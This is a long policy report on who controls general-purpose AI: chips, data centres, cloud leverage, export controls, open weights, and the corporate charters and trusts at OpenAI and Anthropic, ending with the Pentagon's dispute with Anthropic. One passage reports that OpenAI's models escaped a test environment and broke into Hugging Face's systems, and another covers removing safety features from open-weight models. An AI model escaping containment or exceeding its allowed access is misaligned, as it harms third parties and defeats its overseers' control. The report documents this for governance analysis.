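# Public and Private Control of General-Purpose AI

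## Who controls AI models, chips and data centres today

General-purpose AI systems can do many different tasks, such as writing, programming, translating and answering questions. The best known are large language models like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Private companies build nearly all of these systems. Industry now accounts for over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Governments buy general-purpose AI systems, restrict them, finance their makers and sometimes build their own.

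A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and a frontier developer, or lab, is an organisation that trains such models. The most frequently mentioned are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers process huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting the weights until the model's outputs fit the data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on how to release models, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which engineers call inference. Both training and inference need compute, which means the chips and data centres as well as the amount of calculation they supply. Anyone can copy weights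 in hours at almost no cost, while compute is expensive and slow to build, and data centres are visible from satellites. This difference explains much about who can control models and who can control compute.

### Six decision rights

Owning a thing and controlling it often come apart in this industry. Colossus 2, a giant data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, lists its user as Anthropic, a direct competitor. So "who controls AI?" has no single answer, and it helps to split control into decision rights, each of them the power to settle one specific question about a model:

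- to train it, which includes choosing the data and the behaviour to aim for
- to release it, or keep it inside the company
- to choose who may use it
- to set the terms of use
- to change it or withdraw it later
- to take the profits

For a model that runs on servers under its developer's control, the developer usually holds most of these at once. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners instead of releasing it publicly. The political scientist Allison Stanger accepts in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) that this may have been the responsible course. But she objects that one private firm made such an important decision alone, with no public deliberation and no structure to hold it to account.

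Stanger also writes that the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and sets the rules for users. This describes Google well, but OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, which gives the hardware's owners power over them.

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) separates the authority of a model's provider from that of its deployer, the bank, hospital or agency that uses the model. The provider knows most about what the model can do, but it does not know a bank's contracts or who must approve a payment, and it does not bear the main consequences if the payment is wrong. Wang would therefore leave tests and release decisions for frontier models to providers and give deployers final authority over concrete actions. This seems right for ordinary business use, but it does little for a deployer whose provider switches the model off, because the provider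 holds the right to withdraw it.

### From chip to user

The AI supply chain begins with chip designers. Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips. AMD competes with it, Google and Amazon design chips of their own, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. A designer can decline to sell, or decide which customers wait when chips are scarce.

Companies that design AI chips mostly do not manufacture them. Stanford HAI's survey finds that almost all of the computing power behind AI models comes from chips made by a single foundry company, TSMC in Taiwan. If TSMC refused an order or could not fill it, the customer would have almost no other manufacturer to use. TSMC depends on specialised machines from a few suppliers in the United States and allied countries, whose governments can block exports.

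The finished chips go mostly to the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data-centre fleets. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They use some of it for their own models and products. All except Meta rent much of the rest to others through cloud services, and they can refuse a customer capacity or offer it late.

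Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates AI developers' compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same peak computing power.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
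| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Own data centres |

The intervals are wide, especially for DeepMind and Meta, because nobody outside the parent companies knows how they divide their chips. Even a lab with a rich parent company is not automatically entitled to that company's hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a large part of Google's compute goes to outside customers or to other internal uses. Epoch AI also notes that much of the world's AI compute does not serve the top labs, and some of it is used to rank advertisements and videos.

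Deployers and individual users are at the end of the chain. They can refuse to buy, which gives them real power where several models are about equally good. Stanger complains that leaving is harder than it looks, because the context a person has built up over months with one provider does not transfer to another.

### Private and public shares

In 2019, governments and universities owned most of the known AI supercomputing capacity, with American national laboratories in the lead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the public share of known systems' performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while the private share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The remainder comes from systems that have mixed ownership or get more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

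Epoch AI estimates that public computing capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, while private clusters grew 2.7-fold. At those rates, the ratio of private to public capacity rises about elevenfold over six years. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of the largest private one.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of existing systems, and it probably understates the private share. Governments publish details of their supercomputers more readily than companies do, so most of the missing machines are likely to be private.

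Private investment in AI far exceeds public spending in the United States. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in US government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, while private investment reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, fourteen times as much. In Europe, public contracts came to about $3.7 billion over the same twelve years. Chinese funding is harder to classify as public or private. Quartz, reporting on the same survey, gives $12.4 billion of private investment in 2025, but also an estimated $184 billion that government guidance funds have channelled into Chinese AI firms since 2000.

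Spending on buildings and hardware is even larger. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), a quarterly tally of company guidance, lists $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. Microsoft had recently cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

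This money builds sites on the scale of cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts three at the top in November 2026:

- New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts
- Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts
- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 megawatts

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should overtake today's largest data centres in 2028, at about 2,263 megawatts. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch estimates the data centres' power from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The order of today's top two is therefore uncertain. It also depends on the measure, and Epoch ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Anthropic uses both of these sites and rents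 one of them from a competitor.

### How cloud companies gain influence over developers

A developer that rents its compute cannot train a new model or serve its customers without the companies it rents from. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Stanger mentions one lab that has promised to buy $250 billion of services from one cloud provider. A commitment of that size ties the developer's plans to the provider's construction schedule for years.

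Cloud companies often own shares in the AI developers they supply. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes how a cloud company invests in a developer, which then spends much of the money on that company's servers. The cloud company books the spending as revenue, and the growth supports a higher valuation at the developer's next funding round, which raises the value of the cloud company's stake. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by Grogan's count. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and became its primary cloud and training partner; by February 2026 Amazon valued the stake at $60.6 billion. An investor that also sells servers has a reason to encourage a young company to spend more on them, whereas an ordinary investor would press it to spend less.

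Grogan concluded in March 2026 that this financing was already collapsing and that the era of large model developers was over. Spending has risen since then, but Grogan's account of the financing loop is still sound without the forecast.

Cloud companies also have leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic because many business customers reach the two developers' models through a hyperscaler's platform. Some suppliers have a conflict of interest as well. Google rents chips to Anthropic while its own lab competes with it, and SpaceX rents capacity to both Google and Anthropic.

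Developers' dependence on cloud providers is clearer than the influence it gives those providers. A developer that rents from several providers can use competition between them to negotiate, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have spread their business widely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that both are also reportedly interested in having their own hardware. Amazon would hurt itself badly by withholding computing power from a company in which it holds a stake worth tens of billions. The contracts almost automatically give providers influence over price, timing and choice of chip. Providers could plausibly also influence what a developer trains or releases, but this is an inference from bargaining positions.

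Governments can use the same dependence. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern models in use, describes a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to make cloud companies verify the identity of customers who do advanced AI development, much as banks must to prevent money laundering. Later work adds that cloud companies could keep records, check compliance and cut customers off. This approach is attractive because a few companies hold most of the compute and can easily meter it and deny access to it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these same properties favour any state or company that wants to keep others from using compute.

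### What states can refuse

Export controls are the strongest instrument states have used to control the supply of AI chips. The United States forbids companies to ship its most powerful AI chips to China without a licence, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker versions for the Chinese market. The United States and its allies also restrict exports of chipmaking machines, which may matter more in the long run. IFP, an American think tank that favours tight controls, argues that a lack of these machines keeps Huawei and other Chinese firms from producing AI chips at scale.

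The United States has far more AI compute than China. According to estimates collected in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It is harder to say how much of this gap the controls caused. In the supercomputer study, the United States already had about 70% of performance in 2019, before the main controls, and China had about 20%. China's share rose to about 40% in early 2022 and fell to about 15% by March 2025. The fall is consistent with the controls taking effect, but the peak may come from patchy data, according to the study.

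Export controls only partly limit Chinese use of advanced chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Epoch AI also explains that Chinese customers can generally rent controlled chips legally in data centres outside China, subject to checks on who they are and what they do.

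States that host neither the chips nor the developers are in a weaker position. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls them "dependent states", in contrast to the two "producer states", the United States and China, which control about 90% of the relevant computing power. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and users in allied countries lost access without warning.

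Permits, land and power offer less precise control, and that control is more widely shared. A company cannot hide a data centre that draws more electricity than San Diego, or move it once it is built. In the United States, local governments decide on zoning, state commissions regulate the utilities that supply the power, and environmental agencies issue permits for gas turbines. Companies that build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, as at Colossus 2, do not need the utility's supply but still need the permit. Any of these bodies can delay or stop a project, but they cannot decide what a model does once the site is running, and a company refused in one county may build in another. Countries with land, energy and capital can bargain for a role in the AI supply chain, as the United Arab Emirates has done with a planned five-gigawatt campus that the local firm G42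 will build and operate with American companies.

### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights instead of keeping them private, so anyone can download and run the models. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have become particularly important providers of these open-weight models, and OpenAI released two in August 2025.

Publishing a model's weights ends most of the developer's control, because nearly all of that control depended on hosting the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit its rate, detect abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The new holder can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety features and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight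 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the developer cannot trace misuse to its source, and that users can remove any labels that mark the output as AI-generated. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall all the existing copies and that developers cannot make users install a fix.

Of the six rights, the developer keeps the right to train and uses up the right to release. It loses the rights to choose users and to withdraw the model. Its terms of use survive as a licence, which it can enforce in court against a known company but hardly at all against an anonymous one. Whoever hosts the model receives part of the profits.

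When a developer releases a model's weights, control of the model passes to anyone who downloads them. Grogan argues that a government with its own copy can use the model on its own terms, since no vendor can take it away. The same is true for a hospital or a university, but also for criminals, and open-weight models are no longer weak. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in six or seven. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cyber capability.

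Some researchers conclude that control through compute is becoming obsolete. *Beyond Training* cites one who argues that capable open-weight models no longer depend on a small number of cloud providers. This is true of small models but less true of the largest. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which even at four bits each fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any laptop has. Most people who want to use it will have to rent it from someone with a data centre, and that host can monitor use and refuse requests, as a developer can. Hosts therefore have some control over the largest open-weight models, but it is much weaker than control by one company because there are many hosts in several countries.

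### Older technologies and the present holders

States have controlled powerful technologies in different ways. Nuclear technology in the United States began under public ownership. A 1946 law gave a government commission a monopoly on fissile material, and private firms could build reactors only after 1954, under licence. This worked because uranium and plutonium are scarce, countable and hard to produce. In those respects they resemble chips much more than model weights. Most European states ran the telephone network themselves, while the United States left it mainly to one private company, AT&T, but regulated its prices and required it to serve anyone who made a reasonable request. Frontier AI developers have no comparable general duty to serve. Stanger notes that nuclear restraint could develop within a small circle of experts, whereas AI reaches nearly everyone. She wants people to be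 able to move their data between AI providers, as they can keep their number when they change phone companies.

The table below lists the main holders of each right for models that a developer hosts. For open-weight models, whoever runs a copy holds the rights to decide who can use it, set the terms of use and withdraw it.

| Decision right | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
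| To train | Developers, within the capacity that cloud companies and chip suppliers provide | A few local developers, such as Mistral, largely on American-designed chips | Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, within the limits that US chip controls set |
| To release | Developers; a voluntary framework gives the government up to 30 days of early access to some models | Developers, mostly foreign, under EU duties for model providers | Companies, after review by the Cyberspace Administration of China |
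| To choose users | Developers; the federal government, through export licences | Foreign developers; for American models, also the US government | Companies, within state rules |
| To set terms of use | Developers, and cloud companies that resell their models | Developers; deployers decide on concrete uses and carry legal duties of their own | Companies, on terms they negotiate partly with the regulator |
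| To change or withdraw | Developers; the federal government, in effect, through export orders | Developers; EU regulators within the EU market; for American models, in effect also the US government | Companies and the regulator |
| To take the profits | Developers' shareholders, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft; cloud and chip companies through their sales | Mostly foreign shareholders | Company shareholders, including state-backed funds |

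## Company charters, trusts and voting shares

A developer that hosts its own models holds most of the decision rights over them, including the right to release them. In practice, these rights belong to the company's managers and to whoever can overrule them. The company's legal form determines who can overrule the managers and whose interests they have to consider.

### Boards, duties and votes

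In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. Shareholders cannot order the company to withhold a model, but they can elect other directors, vote on mergers and on changes to the charter (the company's founding document), and sue directors who breach their duties of care and loyalty. Courts mostly treat these as duties to act for the shareholders' benefit, and they leave honest, informed business decisions alone.

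Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a form that Delaware law offers to companies with a purpose beyond profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed to sell shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

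This duty allows directors to give up profit but rarely forces them to. Under the Delaware statute, a balancing decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested and at least one sensible person would approve the result. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so someone who is harmed by a model but owns no shares has no claim under it. In a listed company, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue.

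A nonprofit parent has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. If the parent chooses a company's directors, investors can own most of that company without being able to replace anyone on its board.

Companies can also separate votes from ownership by issuing shares with extra votes. Suppose founders' shares carry k votes each, all other shares carry one, and the founders own a fraction s of the shares. The founders then have this fraction of the votes:

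ks / (ks + 1 − s)

If founders own a fraction s of a company's shares, and each of their shares carries k votes while every other share carries one, they hold half the votes when ks = 1 − s, or s = 1/(k + 1). With one vote per share, they need half the shares. With ten, a common choice, they need one eleventh, or about 9.1%, and with twenty they need about 4.8%.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* puts his holding at under 15% of the company and over 50% of the votes. These figures are consistent, since a 15% holding would give about 64% of the votes if all other shares carried one vote each. Zuckerberg can therefore win any ordinary shareholder vote alone, so outside investors who dislike Meta's decisions on releasing models can complain or sell their shares but cannot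 change the board. SpaceX, which owns the maker of the Grok models, adopted a similar structure before going public in June 2026 and gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes.

Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no independent board that could refuse Alphabet's instructions. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a small majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a legal structure with more autonomy, but Google ended the talks in 2021, as the Wall Street Journal reported that year.

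Founder control is common among technology companies, and investors in those companies have done well. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These returns are evidence against the claim that founder control is bad for shareholders, although strong founders may simply be better at getting these terms. The data don't measure how founder control affects people who own no shares.

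### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped the investors' returns, and left the nonprofit's board in charge.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later and that most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. Investors had pressed for his return, and nearly all of the 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026).

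The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the company was worth little without its staff, who could work elsewhere. This is the hardest public test any AI developer's charter has faced, and the charter failed. But it is only one case, and the directors explained very little at the time. A board with a clearer public case might have held out. The causes of the dismissal are still disputed, though an independent review later attributed it to a breakdown in trust.

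In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were obstacles to the plan. A charity has no owners to watch over its assets, so American states give this task to their attorneys general. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in that state.

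Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to analyse the deal. Campaigners petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the campaigners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. But by then, after pressure from both attorneys general, the company had already conceded the main point and agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

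The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware statement contain largely the same conditions:

- The foundation holds special "Class N" shares, with which it appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
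- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one other foundation director had to be in the same position.
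- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares that vote on directors.
- The attorneys general get advance notice of major changes. In California this means 21 days before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.

As written, the second condition is stricter than the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation, because it excludes profit from the decision. However, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never published how it interprets "safety and security". A narrow reading would leave most decisions under the ordinary balancing duty.

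The conditions also have gaps. The California memorandum gives the foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors, but only "the power" to remove them, which leaves room for others to share it. The foundation's control lasts only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its board may give them up. That would presumably count as a change of control, so Attorney General Bonta would get 21 days' notice. But the memorandum gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop the change.

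The OpenAI Foundation could sell its whole stake in the company and still control the board, as Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026) note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. The foundation received about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports.

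Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, tried to undo the restructuring in court, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity's purpose. The case went to trial in spring 2026 but has not reversed it. In September, the foundation still held its Class N shares, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The trial also produced the best evidence so far that the Safety and Security Committee has some effect. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said that nobody had resisted. The dates, models and reasons are not public, so it is hard to tell whether the committee overruled the managers on anything they cared about. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that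 "ensures safety", and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed the tests three days later. Profit is supposed to play no part in these decisions. It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about any of them before the break-in. Its members are part-time directors, and the critics found no sign that they have staff of their own.

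In September 2026, the foundation met the deadline for a second independent director by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' assessment, nine of its eleven directors still sit on both boards, so they would have to supervise themselves. The campaigners also list business conflicts, including a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and another director held personal stakes.

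### Anthropic

Anthropic has no parent charity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, could at first elect one of five directors and was due to elect a majority as time passed and the company raised money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trust now holds a single "Class T" share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board but gives it no right to profits. The five trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and own no Anthropic stock. The four in office at the time of the filing included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

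*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected. They also have to keep their seats on the board filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the charter shortly before the company went public, counts seven seats, four of which belonged to the trust. Because one of the four was vacant, each side had three directors and the trust had no working majority. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

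The October 2026 filing added a second special share, "Class F", for a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public shares' votes.

Giving the founders' shares extra votes might not keep them in control, which helps to explain this unusual design. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, so together they own roughly 10%. If their shares carried ten votes each and all others carried one, they would have about 52% of the votes. But each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and 17%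 of the votes. They would then need about 50 votes per share to keep a majority. The Class F share avoids this problem because its 50.1% does not depend on how many shares the founders own or the company issues.

Public shareholders split the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's cloud computing, mostly hold non-voting Anthropic shares, so their large stakes give them almost no formal say, though they may have influence through their contracts. These shares are also called Class N but are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N.

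The founders' share ends once their joint company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay and the trust will run it afterwards.

It is less clear how others can change or remove the trust. loops found nothing in the pre-listing charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Any such mechanism must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. In 2023 the company said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Mowshowitz reads the new filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees get their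 own class of shares, with votes only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is weakest in a conflict like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when nearly the whole staff sided with the chief executive.

### Whether charters protect the public

OpenAI has made binding promises to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in a memorandum. Anthropic has no comparable agreement. Bonta can take disputes over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end it without the state's consent. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the office can hire experts at the OpenAI Foundation's expense to review major transactions. Bonta has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident.

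However, an attorney general is a politician with other interests, and a state that wants a company to stay has a reason to be lenient with it. The same memorandum includes OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California and several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue.

At Anthropic, enforcement depends mainly on insiders. The trust serves a purpose and has no named beneficiaries who could sue the trustees. Shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, but they are more likely to complain about too little profit than too little caution. According to the filing, public investors generally cannot affect any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

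Anthropic justifies the trust by arguing that people without a financial interest in the company can weigh the public's interests against those of stockholders. A similar argument supports founder control. Investors may be angry when a public company delays a profitable model, but founders who cannot be outvoted can ignore them. This is an advantage if the founders are cautious, but their voting control protects them equally well if they are reckless. At Anthropic, only the trust's directors could then stop them.

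Some critics think mission-driven boards are too weak. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about the two delays partly answers this criticism. OpenAI's directors also tried to impose their judgment in 2023, but most of them lost their seats.

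The law professor Jesse Fried has the opposite worry, that an independent board can have too much power. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, kept an independent board after Unilever bought it, and that board's political decisions led several American states to sell almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. Fried told Fortune that the directors "could do whatever they wanted" and that nobody could easily remove them. The magazine sees the same problem in OpenAI's original structure. It also applies to Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors.

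Both criticisms can be right. A board may be legally accountable to nobody and still be unable to act against the people who build the models. Giving directors more formal power does little to solve the second problem. A safety committee would be harder to ignore if it had its own technical staff, early information and a public record of its decisions. OpenAI's committee seems to lack at least the staff and the public record.

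The two attorneys general achieved more than any of the boards. Without them, OpenAI's nonprofit would probably have lost control of the business. Even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which holds that the outcome still goes against the charity's mission, calls it a substantial improvement on the first plan. The officials had leverage because OpenAI had started as a charity and needed them not to oppose its restructuring. Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic never put their businesses under a charity, so no attorney general has the same leverage over them.

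## Government contracts and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments are also customers of AI developers. A customer cannot appoint a developer's directors, but it can set conditions before it signs a contract and buy elsewhere if the developer refuses them. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went much further and labelled Anthropic a risk to national security. Two courts have since disagreed about whether this was legal.

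### What a supplier controls after delivery

An AI supplier can keep some control over a model after selling it. It can write limits into the contract and train the model to refuse certain requests. If it hosts the model, it can also monitor use, block requests and close accounts. The customer usually depends on the same supplier for the next version.

A developer loses much of this control when its model runs on a military network. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic supplies Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read them. To change anything, Anthropic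 has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. This account comes from Anthropic's staff, but the government did not dispute it.

Anthropic could therefore limit military use only through trained refusals and the contract. Refusals work on every copy of the model without supervision, but they are crude. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic arranged a fix. A contract can distinguish between uses that look identical to the model, such as searching phone records from abroad and searching those of Americans. But Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the contract terms and could not see whether the Pentagon followed them.

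A government buyer can respond to a supplier's list of forbidden uses by demanding a clause that allows "any lawful use". This removes the list and lets the government's own lawyers decide, in the first instance, what the law permits. The buyer can also keep several suppliers so that it can replace one that refuses, or it can exclude a supplier altogether. The Pentagon did all three in 2026.

### From a contract to a ban

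In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had received a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for the Pentagon to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

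That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction, and Anthropic agreed to drop most but not these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days, as ASIS International's *DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic* recounts.

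Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but Michael understood it as a demand for the right to approve military operations. Later, an Anthropic executive talking with a software vendor questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Judge Lin found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to stop it.

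On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial production, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

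Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most about $25 million a quarter, a tiny fraction of what the company spends on computing. Hegseth's order to contractors was far more dangerous. Google had its own Pentagon contract and Amazon sells the Pentagon cloud services, so the order, taken literally, would have made both stop renting chips to Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

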